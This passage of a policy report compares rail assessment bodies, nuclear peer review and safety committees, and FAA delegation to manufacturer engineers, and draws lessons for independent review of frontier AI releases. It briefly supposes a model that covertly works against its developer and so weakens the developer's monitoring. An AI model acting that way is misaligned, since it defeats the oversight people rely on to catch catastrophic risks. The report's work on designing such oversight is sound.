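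In March 2026 a new edition replaced the three types with two, type A and "type non-A". European Accreditation, the association of European accreditors, says in *Publication of the new international standards* that this reduces ambiguity. The change also removes some information, because "non-A" alone does not show whether the assessor works for the company it is judging. According to NATA, one body may be type A for some work and non-A for other work, so a client should ask which type applies to its particular job. An in-house body must have an internal agreement with the organisation it serves.

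*New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), from CITA, the international association of vehicle inspectors, explains that every inspection body must be impartial, whichever of the two types of independence it has. An in-house assessor may therefore share an employer with the engineers, but must not let that employer influence its findings.

Accredited bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. Certificates will probably show both sets of types until March 2029. Railway assessors will presumably have to move as well, because the railway regulation refers to the 2012 edition and "its subsequent amendments".

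### The signalling assessor is a different role

The independent safety assessor of signalling systems under EN 50129 does much the same work as an assessment body but has a different legal status.

EU law requires an assessment body for any significant change, whether in signalling, trains or how a company is organised. The body must prove its competence and independence to an accreditor or another authority. The independent safety assessor's role comes from technical standards, which describe the competence and independence the assessor should have but, as Jovicic points out, do not require the assessor to be accredited.

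This matters when one assessor receives the other's report. An assessment body may reject a signalling assessor's findings unless it can verify the assessor's competence, independence and methods, or ask for more checks. For Europe's common train control system, EU rules avoid the problem by requiring an assessment body to do the work that the signalling standards give to the independent safety assessor. Elsewhere, a company can save money by appointing one accredited body that meets both sets of requirements.

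### Where the railway system is weak

The proposer chooses the assessor and normally pays it. ISO/IEC 17020 forbids an assessor from paying its staff in a way that influences their findings, but the proposer can still hire a more agreeable assessor next time. Surveillance by the accreditor helps, because an assessor that approves everything could lose its accreditation, but an accreditor that reads only a sample of the reports may take years to notice.

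An accredited scope can also be too broad to show a client what an assessment body is competent to judge. In 2018, three years after the regulation began to apply, the railway agency received a formal request to fix its competence requirements because they were too broad for accreditors to apply consistently. The category "rolling stock", for instance, did not specify whether a body had to know about brakes, wheels, electrical equipment or aerodynamics. A body could in principle hold the right accreditation for the new brakes without having anyone who understood them. The agency responded with 26 pages of more detailed requirements.

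Another request that year showed that assessors disagreed about what their job involved. Accreditation had confirmed that they were fit to do the work but had not settled how deep it should go. Some examined the proposer's work in depth, while others checked only that the proposer had gone through each step and expected an independent safety assessor to do any deeper technical work. Regulators and other assessment bodies could not accept the shallower reports without extra checks, which the system is meant to make unnecessary.

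### What AI developers could copy

The hypothetical developer could adopt some of this procedure by contract, without a new institution. It could appoint an assessor before it finishes its tests, let the assessor decide privately what to examine, and agree to respond in writing to any conclusion it rejects.

The developer could also use the six criteria for a significant change, since they don't depend on numbers. Its new model is novel and complex, and the worst credible outcome is very many deaths. The developer can withdraw the model from its own employees fairly easily, which makes the change less significant. But its ability to monitor the model depends partly on claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against it, and nobody outside has examined that claim yet. The change is therefore significant. The criterion about combined changes would be particularly useful later, because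 a developer may update a model many times without any single update seeming important. An outsider should check the developer's decision about whether a change is significant, as with its severity grades, which would improve on the railway rule.

Other parts need an accreditor but little new science. An accreditor could check how an AI assessor handles conflicts of interest, pays its staff and chooses people for each job, and whether it keeps proper records. ISO/IEC 17020 is general enough for this. Jovicic explains that the standard can apply to bodies that compare an activity with the requirements of a process, and a developer's safety framework is partly a set of such requirements.

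This would exclude assessors that are badly run or have serious conflicts of interest, but it would not show that an assessor can tell a strong biology test from a weak one. The accreditor would also need an agreed list of what assessors must know. The railway agency's experience suggests that listing broad fields such as "rolling stock" would not be enough, and a certificate for "AI safety" would be even less informative to a client.

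Deciding whether the risk is acceptable is harder still, because all three railway methods depend on knowledge that frontier AI lacks.

| Railway method | What it would need for the hypothetical model | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Widely recognised rules that control misuse or covert behaviour when a developer follows them | Developers have their own frameworks, but no shared rules with a record of working |
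| Reference system | An earlier model with similar functions, used under similar conditions, that has proved acceptably safe | A more capable model differs in exactly the respect that creates the risk |
| Explicit estimate | A credible estimate of the risk and a legal limit to compare it with | No agreed limit, and estimates that depend heavily on assumptions |

The reference method is the most promising for small updates. If a developer changes only a model's writing style, the previous version may be a fair comparison, as long as tests show that the model's dangerous abilities have not changed. The method fails for a large jump in ability. Even a year of safe use would be weak evidence about a catastrophe that is expected to be rare.

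The regulation requires that minor changes in the assumptions behind an explicit estimate not significantly change the resulting safety requirements. This condition would be hard to meet in AI safety cases. In the cyber case that Barrett and colleagues examined, slightly lower confidence in each component sharply reduced confidence in the whole. An assessor could reasonably refuse to rely on such an estimate, but has no agreed alternative to ask for.

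The regulation allows a proposer to use a code of practice that is not widely recognised, if the proposer justifies the code and the assessment body accepts it. An AI developer could offer its own safety framework on the same basis. The assessor would then have to decide what counts as safe enough, which goes beyond an assessor's role, as well as whether the developer had achieved it.

The railway practice of accepting one assessment report everywhere would also be hard to reproduce for AI. Even on railways, a report carries over only if the system will have the same functions and operating conditions, and if the new user applies equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. An opinion on the hypothetical model's use by employees would therefore not cover its release to the public, because the users and their intentions would be different. If the developer later gave the model new tools, its functions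 would change, and the developer would need at least a further assessment of what those tools made possible.

The developer's right to overrule the assessor needs the most care. On the railway, a public authority supervises the proposer and can act on a substantial safety risk. If no regulator supervises the model's developer in this way, no one outside the company may see its written reasons for rejecting a finding. The contract should therefore require the developer to send those reasons to a named outsider, such as a government AI institute, before employees start using the model.

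Until AI has an accreditor and agreed criteria, Article 12 of the railway regulation offers a sensible precedent. It lets a proposer appoint an unaccredited body to assess a change that other countries will not have to recognise, provided the body is still competent, independent and impartial. Jovicic wants companies to do this only in exceptional cases, and wants the report to list every requirement the authority relaxed. The hypothetical developer could appoint its assessor on similar terms. The report would then state that the assessor is unaccredited and list the criteria for acceptable risk that the assessor had to choose for itself.

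## Commissioning peer review, as the nuclear industry does

A railway company hires an accredited body to judge its risk assessment, but a British nuclear operator does much more of the judging with its own employees. The operator, called the licensee, holds a nuclear site licence that requires it to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspects those arrangements. When it has confidence in them, it can send its own inspectors where they are needed most.

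Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, since their own staff are usually the reviewers who know most about the model.

### Four layers of review

Suppose a licensee wants to replace the control system for a reactor's emergency cooling pumps. Its engineers write a safety case for the change, and that case then goes through up to four layers of review.

| Layer | Who carries it out | What they do | What they can do about a bad case |
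|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own checks | The engineers who wrote the case, and their managers | Check the evidence and reasoning before anyone else reads them | Correct it |
| Independent peer review | Competent people who took no part in the work, often employees of the licensee | Question the case and ask the authors to justify it | Raise comments and take unresolved ones to senior management |
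| Nuclear safety committee | At least seven members, at least one of them independent | Considers the most significant proposals | Advise the licensee to reject it |
| Regulator | ONR | Inspects the licensee's arrangements and can demand the documents | Use its legal powers |

ONR's guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), notes that some companies call the second layer independent nuclear safety assessment. Inspectors look for peer review, in proportion to the hazard, of every new safety case and of every change to an existing one that may affect nuclear safety. The committee sees fewer cases. In *Licence Condition 13* (2024), ONR expects licensees to send the committee plant modifications in the most safety-significant class, which would probably include the cooling pumps.

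The layers overlap so that one can catch what another missed, but they are only useful if the people in each layer do their own work. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, found that the firm acting as independent adviser had supported the aircraft's safety case without properly reading it. ONR has since included lessons from that inquiry in its guide to inspecting how licensees produce safety cases.

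### "Suitably qualified and experienced"

Licence Condition 12 requires that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" perform duties that may affect the safety of operations or that the licence conditions assign. The wording, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), specifies no particular degree or minimum years of experience. The licensee has to work out what knowledge and experience each duty requires, then show that the person doing it has them. ONR applies this to reviewers as well as the people who operate the plant.

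For the cooling pumps, the licensee would need a reviewer who understands control software and another who knows how quickly the reactor heats up if the pumps stop, since one person may not know both. The licensee can bring in outside specialists. The Nuclear Institute's *Peer Review Forum* describes an industry group that helps with this by considering how to use people with rare skills from other companies. The group also lets its members compare their review processes, and it has updated the industry's guide to peer review of safety cases.

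ONR also expects reviewers to have "status and gravitas" and training in how to influence people. These matter as well as technical skill, because a reviewer who finds a fault in the pump software still has to persuade a project director to delay the work.

Oversight staff can also now earn a professional qualification from the Nuclear Institute, according to the March 2025 update of the Safety Directors Forum's industry guide, *Independent Oversight* (2024). A general qualification in oversight would not show that its holder understands pump controls.

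The weakness of Condition 12 is that the licensee judges the competence of its own reviewers. ONR can inspect the licensee's arrangements for doing this and can insist on approving them. It can also remove a "duly authorised person" (someone who controls and supervises operations that may affect plant safety) if it thinks that person unfit, but the condition gives it no such power over an ordinary peer reviewer. On railways, by contrast, an accreditor would have interviewed some of the assessor's staff.

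### Staying independent on the licensee's payroll

Employees can meet ONR's definition of independence, which is freedom from conditions that threaten a person's ability to do the job without bias. A reviewer can show independence by having no direct management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions. An engineer from another part of the company could meet all three criteria when reviewing the cooling pumps.

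The reviewer may have other work, but when reviewing, they should report to people who are not responsible for delivering the project. ONR expects a company's independent reviewers to have a direct line to the company's most senior nuclear safety director and, through that director, to the board.

Most licensees are also expected to have a permanent independent oversight function, which inspects the company's work as well as its documents. The Safety Directors Forum recommends giving it a written mandate, endorsed at the most senior level, with authority to "go anywhere, look at anything". The mandate should list any exclusions and give the staff a way to raise concerns outside their own management chain, which they would need if, for example, the pump project's director were also their boss.

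ONR separates challenge from advice and wants different people to do each, in separate teams if necessary. An adviser might help the pump engineers choose a method for finding hazards, and would then have a stake in that method, whereas a challenger asks the engineers to justify their choice. But ONR's guide lists peer review of safety cases as both challenge and advice, so anyone told that a case has been peer reviewed should still ask whether the reviewer had advised the people who wrote it.

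These arrangements give reviewers technical independence and a good deal of managerial independence, but not financial independence, because the licensee still pays their salaries and decides on their promotions.

### Closing comments and escalating disputes

Suppose the reviewer finds that the pump engineers tested the new software for a sudden loss of power but not for a gradual drop in voltage. ONR expects the licensee to record the issue, rank it by its significance for safety, and set an action with a realistic deadline. Somebody must then confirm that the engineers completed the action and that it resolved the issue, because the engineers might complete the action by adding a paragraph about voltage to the safety case without running the missing test.

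If the engineers refuse to run the test, the reviewer can take the dispute further:

1. The reviewers send management a formal letter of safety concern.
2. Management replies formally. If it decides not to act, it records why.
3. The reviewers can take the matter up to the senior safety director and the board, and can advise management to halt the work.

A letter still leaves the decision with management. The oversight function has more power at a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until certain people agree. ONR looks for arrangements that require the function's agreement before significant steps, such as starting up new plant or returning a reactor to service.

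### The nuclear safety committee

The next layer is a nuclear safety committee that includes outsiders. Licence Condition 13 requires licensees to have a committee of at least seven people, with at least five present at each meeting. At least one independent member must attend, so a valid meeting could consist of four insiders and one outsider. ONR encourages licensees to appoint more outsiders than the minimum.

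Its test of independence is stricter for independent committee members than for peer reviewers. An independent member may not benefit from the licensee in any way except through fees for sitting on the committee. That rules out employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Someone whose firm works for the licensee may qualify if internal barriers keep that person strictly separate from the work. A retired employee may join, but may not be the only independent member.

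The regulator also has some control over who sits on the committee. The licensee must send it each member's qualifications, current posts and relevant experience, and must remove a member if the regulator disagrees with the appointment. Together, the members must be able to give authoritative advice on any matter likely to come before them, though no one member has to understand everything.

The committee, which includes outsiders, may only advise. The licensee must not ask it to approve or endorse a safety case, and the licensee's managers and board remain responsible for the decision. The committee may tell the licensee that a case is inadequate and recommend rejecting it, but unlike in-house reviewers, it cannot hold up a project at a hold point.

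The licensee can't easily hide that advice from the regulator. It must send the regulator a full record of every committee meeting within 14 days, and the minutes should include any differences of professional opinion. If it intends to reject the advice, it must tell the regulator as soon as practicable and explain why. It must also give its reasons to the committee's chair, who passes them on to the members.

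These rules depend on what counts as advice. Under ONR's 2024 guide, a recommendation is advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or break a licence condition. Anything else is a point for consideration, which the licensee may reject without telling the regulator. This spares the regulator minor suggestions, but it also lets a committee of mostly inside members play down a serious concern by calling it a point for consideration. The full record of the meeting partly guards against this, because an inspector can read it and question the label.

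If a licensee needs advice before the committee can meet, it may use an urgent procedure that ONR, the regulator, has approved in advance. The licensee should reach as many members as practicable, including an independent one if possible. The committee must then consider the matter again at a proper meeting at the earliest opportunity. ONR does not allow licensees to use this procedure for operational convenience or "commercial expediency".

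The committee should also look beyond individual safety cases, for example at staff cuts, outsourcing and how well the company learns from accidents elsewhere. ONR concedes that a licensee's compliance with Condition 13 does not necessarily show that its committee is effective. A committee could meet on time, with the right people present, and still miss a fault in a pump's software.

### When no fully independent expert exists

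The United States was short of independent experts when it planned underground repositories for nuclear waste, because the Department of Energy had employed or funded many of the people who understood the subject. A repository must also contain its waste for thousands of years, so nobody can test the whole system before using it. Its safety case depends on conceptual models, which are simplified accounts of processes such as the movement of water through rock.

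In February 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published NUREG-1297, a guide to peer review for nuclear waste repositories. It recommends peer review when testing, alternative calculations or established standards cannot settle whether the work is adequate. Reviewers examine the assumptions, methods and conclusions, and consider other ways to interpret the data. The guide distinguishes this from a technical review, which checks work against existing requirements.

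Under NUREG-1297, a peer must know the subject at least well enough to do the original work, and must not have taken part in that work, supervised it, advised on it or already reviewed it. As far as practical, the peer should also be free enough from funding ties to review the work impartially.

If a reviewer is not fully independent, the review report must explain why the organisers did not choose someone equally qualified and more independent. The guide also calls for a balanced group, so that members with similar views or employers do not dominate it.

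The guide is still in use. For the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, the US rule in eCFR's *Peer review* requires the Department of Energy to document peer reviews of its conceptual models, waste analysis and evaluation of engineered barriers, and to conduct those reviews in a way compatible with NUREG-1297. The Environmental Protection Agency checks this. Its *CARD 27* assesses whether the department completed the reviews and, separately, whether it conducted them in the required way.

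NUREG-1297 is more explicit than the British guidance about money and earlier involvement in the work, while the British guidance relies more on whom the reviewer reports to. Neither can create independent experts where there are none, but the American rule makes organisers look for them and admit in writing when they have used reviewers who are less independent. A company could still write a bland sentence about limited availability, so its explanation would be more convincing if it listed the people it had considered and why it rejected each one.

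### Reviewers who watch the work

A reviewer who sees only the finished case may be too late to change much. Earthquake specialists tried to solve this with participatory peer review panels, which follow a study from the start.

A seismic hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake with a given strength. Strong earthquakes are rare at most sites, so the estimate depends heavily on expert judgment. In the 1980s, two large studies of the central and eastern United States produced very different estimates for the same nuclear sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) was set up to find out how such studies should be done. It concluded in 1997 that many of the differences came from how the two studies had gathered and combined expert opinion.

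In the more elaborate SSHAC studies, the panel comments on the plan before the work starts. Its members then attend workshops where specialists present data and defend competing models. The panel sends the study team written comments, which the team must answer. Finally, the panel reads the draft report and writes a closing letter saying whether the team has dealt with the panel's concerns.

The panel reviews the process as well as the technical work. One of its main tasks is to judge whether the team considered the full range of technically defensible views, so a panel member can accept a study while preferring a different answer. This standard is useful for subjects that have no established answer to check against.

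Reviewers understand a study better when they watch the work being done. Suppose the study team leaves out a fault near the site because one old survey found it inactive. A panel member who notices this at the first workshop can ask for newer data, which may take a few weeks. A reviewer who first notices it in the final report might have to ask for a year of new modelling, and will be under strong pressure to accept that the fault makes little difference. The report may also not mention the fault, so the reviewer might never notice.

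SSHAC recognised that reviewers who participate in a study can lose their objectivity. If panel members suggest a different model partway through the study and the team adopts it, they are partly judging their own idea at the end. They may also have come to like the team. SSHAC's procedure makes the study team, not the panel, responsible for the result, but panel members can still feel attached to it.

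NUREG-1297 would probably exclude such a person from a later review, since it rules out anyone who has already reviewed or advised on the work. ONR's test could exclude them too, if their suggestions helped to develop the ideas in the case. Early review is still worthwhile, because some mistakes are very hard to correct later. It would be better to use a panel during the work and then give the finished case to at least one equally expert reader who had no part in it. The panel should ask questions and identify gaps, but leave the team to choose the solutions, as railway assessors do.

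### What a developer could copy now

The hypothetical developer could set up an internal review line without waiting for a law. The reviewers would work outside the part of the company that builds and sells the model. They would report to a senior safety executive with no responsibility for the release date, and could go directly to the board. They would need a written mandate to see any test, document or internal message relevant to the three claims, and a hold point before employees start using the model. Nuclear licensees have similar arrangements, so the main obstacle for a developer is unwillingness to accept delay.

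Reviewers' pay needs more attention than the nuclear guidance gives it. AI companies often give employees shares, and a reviewer whose shares might rise sharply after a successful release has a financial interest in that release, however separate their reporting line is. The developer could reduce this conflict by paying reviewers mostly in salary, and should at least disclose the conflict.

The second practice to copy is a safety committee with outside members. For the hypothetical model, the committee would need at least a biologist who understands weapons risks, a specialist in getting past safeguards, and someone who studies covert behaviour in models. ONR's minimum of one outsider would be too low here, because one person could not challenge the developer's staff on all three subjects. A more sensible rule would be to have an outside member for each claim and require that member to attend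 whenever the committee discusses that claim.

ONR's rule about fees would exclude many obvious candidates, including researchers whom the developer also pays to test its models. If the developer can't find anyone else, it could use the NUREG-1297 rule and publish its reasons for choosing a less independent person. The developer should form the committee before the main tests begin. ONR suggests something similar for new nuclear sites, where a committee may start in "shadow" form before the company has a licence.

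The committee would also need a right to be heard:

- The board receives its advice directly and answers in writing.
- The minutes record disagreements, including those of a single member.
- A named government AI institute receives the minutes within 14 days, and hears of any advice the developer intends to reject before the developer acts.
- The developer may use an urgent procedure for a safety emergency, but not because a competitor is about to release a model.

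The developer could also use both early and late review. Early review would be most valuable for claim (a), that the model gives novices little help towards a biological weapon. An uplift study takes time and needs volunteers, and if its two groups start with different levels of skill, no reviewer can repair the comparison afterwards. Outside biologists should therefore see the design before the study starts. Late review by a fresh reader matters more for claim (c), that the model does not covertly work against its developer, because anyone who has spent months with the developer's researchers, including an embedded evaluator, may miss the same signs they do.

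A developer cannot copy the regulator's role by itself. A nuclear licensee needs ONR's approval to change its committee's terms of reference, and ONR can visit to check that the reviewers are doing their job. A developer that set up its own committee could weaken or dissolve it after one unwelcome meeting. Promising to notify the AI institute of any such change would make this harder to do quietly, but the institute might have no power to prevent it. The internal reviewers and the committee should therefore work alongside the independent organisation that judges all three claims, not replace it.

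## Letting the developer's own engineers make findings, as aviation does

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's own engineers act on the agency's behalf. An engineer employed by Boeing can find that part of a Boeing aircraft meets the regulations, and the FAA may accept that finding without repeating the analysis. The FAA calls people and companies with such powers designees. By contrast, a British nuclear licensee's reviewers can criticise a safety case but do not act for the regulator.

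Letting a developer's own engineers make findings could suit frontier AI, because the people who know a model best mostly work for its developer. But those employees would be judging their employer's work. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, investigators asked whether the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing.

### Why the regulator delegates

Before an airliner may carry passengers, somebody has to check a vast number of drawings, calculations and test reports against the regulations, and the FAA does not employ enough people to do it all. In *Aviation Safety* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 13,600 designees did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work. These designees included doctors who examine pilots and people who give flying tests, as well as engineers.

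Federal law allows the FAA Administrator to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private individuals, called designees. The FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017) gives a reason besides workload for doing so, which is that designees know the latest technology, while FAA specialists understand the regulations that allow its safe use. A designee must follow the same procedures as an FAA engineer doing the same job.

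The manufacturer still has to show that its design complies, and the designee checks the evidence and decides whether it does. If the designee refuses to approve the data, the manufacturer can't overrule the decision. It can only produce better evidence or take the question to the FAA. In the railway system, by contrast, the proposer may reject the assessment body's opinion.

### Becoming a designated engineering representative

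A designated engineering representative (DER) is an engineer or test pilot the FAA has authorised to approve technical data. The FAA's regulation on designees, *Representatives of the Administrator*, lists nine fields for DERs, including structures, engines and noise.

Anyone may apply, but the FAA's *Designee Management Policy* (2025) sets minimum qualifications and allows no exceptions for DERs. Applicants need eight years of increasingly responsible engineering experience, and an engineering degree can count for up to four of those years. They must know the relevant regulations thoroughly and have significant experience working directly with the FAA.

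Some work, such as approving aircraft software, has stricter requirements. To approve software at the three most critical levels, A to C, an applicant must have spent at least four of the past ten years developing or reviewing such software and be proficient in at least one programming language used for it. For level D, one year of experience is enough.

The rest of the appointment follows a fixed order:

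1. The applicant completes an online course, which ends in a test, before applying.
2. The applicant documents their experience and names three technical references and three character references, who may be the same people. The technical references must have seen the applicant's work at first hand and know enough to judge it.
3. The FAA puts qualified applicants in a pool. It evaluates one only when it needs another designee and has the staff to manage one.
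4. An FAA specialist, preferably from the same discipline, reviews the application and may call the references.
5. A panel of at least two people interviews the applicant, or records why it did not need to. The panel must agree on whether to recommend appointment, and may recommend less authority than the applicant requested, but not more.

The third step keeps the FAA from appointing more designees than it can supervise. An excellent engineer may wait in the pool indefinitely because the local office has nobody free to check their work.

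The FAA records a designee's authority in broad terms, on a chart of technical areas and parts of the aircraft, and adds limits where it thinks they are necessary. It warns its staff against limits so narrow that they burden the agency. Instead, it normally decides project by project whether the designee may use that authority, because competence depends on the job. For example, an engineer may be competent to apply a rule on structural loads to a rack of electronics but not to a pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds the air in the cabin. Even these broad charts are more precise than the railway accreditation category "rolling stock".

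### Supervision, renewal and dismissal

A designee's first appointment normally lasts about a year. Designees must complete training every year, and the FAA suspends those who miss the deadline. FAA engineers review a sample of each designee's work and may watch tests. They rate the designee's technical work, procedures and professional conduct. The designee's FAA manager gives an overall rating within the first 12 months. A designee with a satisfactory rating gets another review a year later.

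Designees must also tell the FAA early about new technology and unusual design features, and the FAA rates them on this. A regulator that checks only a sample depends on insiders to point out what it should look at.

The FAA can end a designation for any reason it considers appropriate. When it dismisses a DER for poor work or misconduct, a three-person panel reviews the case, and two of the panelists must have had no part in the decision. A company designee also loses the designation when they leave the employer that recommended them.

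If a designation required the employer's recommendation, the FAA regulation also lets the employer end it by written request. A manufacturer could use this rule to remove a strict designee. It must give the FAA a reason, so an alert official might notice if the request came just after a dispute. The FAA also tells new designees to report any pressure from company management immediately, but an engineer who does so still has to work with those managers afterwards.

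### Company engineers, consultants and company units

The FAA uses three arrangements, which differ in who pays the designee and how directly the FAA supervises them.

| | Company DER | Consultant DER | Member of a company's authorised unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The employer | Clients | The company that runs the unit |
| Whose work they judge | Normally only the employer's | Any client's | Work within the company's authorisation |
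| Who selects them | The FAA, after the employer endorses them | The FAA | The company, under procedures the FAA has approved |
| Who manages their work for the FAA | An FAA specialist | An FAA specialist | The company's unit, under FAA supervision |

A company DER must report to a manager senior enough to protect them from pressure by other departments. A consultant DER doesn't depend on one employer, but still needs clients to come back. Neither is fully independent financially, and the company DER is less so than the consultant.

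The third arrangement, organization designation authorization (ODA), delegates authority to a company instead of to individual engineers. The FAA began accepting applications for it in November 2006. The company sets up a unit of at least two people, including an administrator, to make findings for the FAA. The company must write a manual that covers the unit's powers, how the unit's members are chosen and trained, what records it keeps and how the company audits it. The FAA approves the manual before granting the ODA.

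The FAA's *Supportive Policy for Memorandum AVS60-FY24-PM04* requires engineers in these units to meet much the same criteria as DERs, including the eight years of experience, the three technical references and the company's statement of competence.

But the FAA now mainly supervises the company's system for managing these engineers, much as ONR inspects a nuclear licensee's arrangements. It used to manage each engineer directly. Supervising the system takes fewer officials and lets the company move its experts to wherever the project needs them, but it also puts another layer of company management between an engineer who sees a problem and the regulator.

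### What a designee signs

A DER approves data on one document, Form 8110-3, the "Statement of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards". The form for a new flight control program would list each report the DER relied on, with its title and its version or date. It would also cite the exact section of the regulations and the version of that rule, and show whether the DER was approving the data or only recommending that the FAA approve it.

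The DER must not sign until all the supporting evidence is available and they understand it. Other engineers may help, but whoever signs takes responsibility for the approval, and the FAA does not protect designees from being sued over their findings.

There is no official procedure for withdrawing a submitted form. If a DER later discovers a mistake, they must tell the FAA so that the agency can work with the manufacturer to correct it. If the mistake concerns a repair already made to an aircraft, the only formal remedy is an airworthiness directive, a legal order to fix an unsafe condition. Unit members in a company with an ODA use a similar form, 8100-9.

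Each form covers a narrow question, such as whether these reports show that this program complies with this rule. A DER who signs one does not certify that the whole aircraft is safe. The FAA reserves broader decisions for itself:

- which regulations apply to the aircraft, and what extra conditions to impose where those regulations don't cover a new feature;
- exemptions, and claims that an unusual design is as safe as one that follows the rules;
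- what an unclear regulation means;
- whether an aircraft in service is unsafe, and what its owners must do about it.

The FAA never lets an individual DER issue the certificate for an aircraft design, although it may let selected organisations issue some certificates. If a manufacturer wants to use unproven technology, it must ask the FAA whether delegation is appropriate. The FAA usually approves the test plans for new techniques and materials itself. When deciding whether to delegate other tasks, it considers how much its own staff and the proposed designee know, how the task affects safety, and how politically sensitive the task is.

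Under this system, the regulator decides what is safe enough, and the designee decides whether the evidence meets that standard. But the regulator can reserve a question for itself only if it knows the question exists.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people.

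Both aircraft had flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down when an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On both flights the sensor readings were wrong, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

The members of Boeing's ODA unit, whom Boeing called authorised representatives, made findings on the MAX for the FAA. There were roughly 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. The FAA gave the unit more of the certification work as the project went on, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

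The first version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, Boeing made it work at low speeds too, let it respond to a single sensor, and allowed it to move the aircraft's tail about four times as far at each activation. These changes made a false activation much more dangerous, but many of the FAA officials involved did not know about them or did not understand what they meant. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which aviation authorities from several countries examined the certification, reported in 2019 that different groups of FAA officials had received different pieces of information about MCAS, so it was hard for anyone to see the whole risk.

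*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, identifies another gap. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within about four seconds. According to the committee, four authorised representatives knew about the test result and none of them told the FAA.

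The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some may have resisted the pressure, and people can mean different things by "undue". The second figure is more worrying, because a regulator that relies on representatives to report pressure will hear of too few cases if almost a third of them are afraid to report it.

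Delegation was not the only cause. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of those pilots of fraud the following year. The staff were responsible for pilot training requirements, which the FAA had not delegated, but keeping a decision does not help much if the company misleads the officials who make it.

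The House committee also found that FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including in a dispute over whether debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. Even if the FAA had done every check itself, its specialists would have faced some of the same pressure from their managers.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed the rules through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's ODA unit individually, which gives it back some of the control it has over DERs. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise unit members, so that an engineer with a concern can call someone outside the company.

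The law also makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning duties that conflict with the FAA work. Even a manager who never asks for a signature may therefore break the law by leaving an engineer no time to read the evidence.

The FAA must now examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond before it delegates a finding on a critical design feature. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption itself before delegating the MCAS assessment. It would still have needed Boeing to disclose the simulator result, and the law now requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and penalizes them for withholding it.

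The act also created an expert panel to examine manufacturers' safety management and their ODA units. Its final report, published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit's management, which reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against unit members, especially through their salaries and ranking for furloughs. It also found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture.

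Pressure through pay is much harder to regulate than threats. An engineer who refuses to approve a report may get a smaller rise 18 months later, and nobody, perhaps not even the manager, could say for certain why. Being able to report directly to the FAA does little for an engineer who cannot prove that the two are connected.

### The case for delegation

Despite the MAX, there are good reasons to keep delegation, the most obvious being cost. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Even with the money, the FAA would have to recruit many of those people from manufacturers, where they had gained their experience.

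The company's engineers also know details that the final report may leave out. An engineer who has followed a control system for five years knows which tests failed the first time and which drawings changed late. An official who sees only the final report might not know to ask about either. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary to review the FAA's certification process concluded that the delegation system was sound and recommended keeping it.

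The strongest argument for delegation is its long record. The federal regulation on designees dates from 1962, and aircraft that designees helped certify have since carried billions of passengers. American passenger airlines had no mass-fatality crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

This record is less conclusive than it looks. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to it, and the American figure leaves out both MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. Most of those years also involved familiar designs and rules that engineers had revised after earlier accidents. The record supports letting designees check routine work against established standards, but it is much weaker evidence for letting them judge a new system whose dangers nobody yet understands.

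### What frontier AI would need

Copying this system for frontier AI would first require a public authority that makes findings it could delegate. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain has one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models, but a developer does not need certification from either before using a model. The European Commission can enforce duties on providers of general-purpose models and appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf. But those experts are meant to be independent, not the provider's own employees, and the Commission does not certify models before release.

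Even a new authority with legal powers would lack rules like those that FAA designees apply. The hypothetical developer's biologist could fill in a version of Form 8110-3 for claim (a), that the model gives novices little help towards a biological weapon, and list the uplift study and the automated tests. But they would have to leave the applicable requirement blank, because no regulation defines how much help is too much. The biologist would have to choose that limit, which the FAA would never let a designee do.

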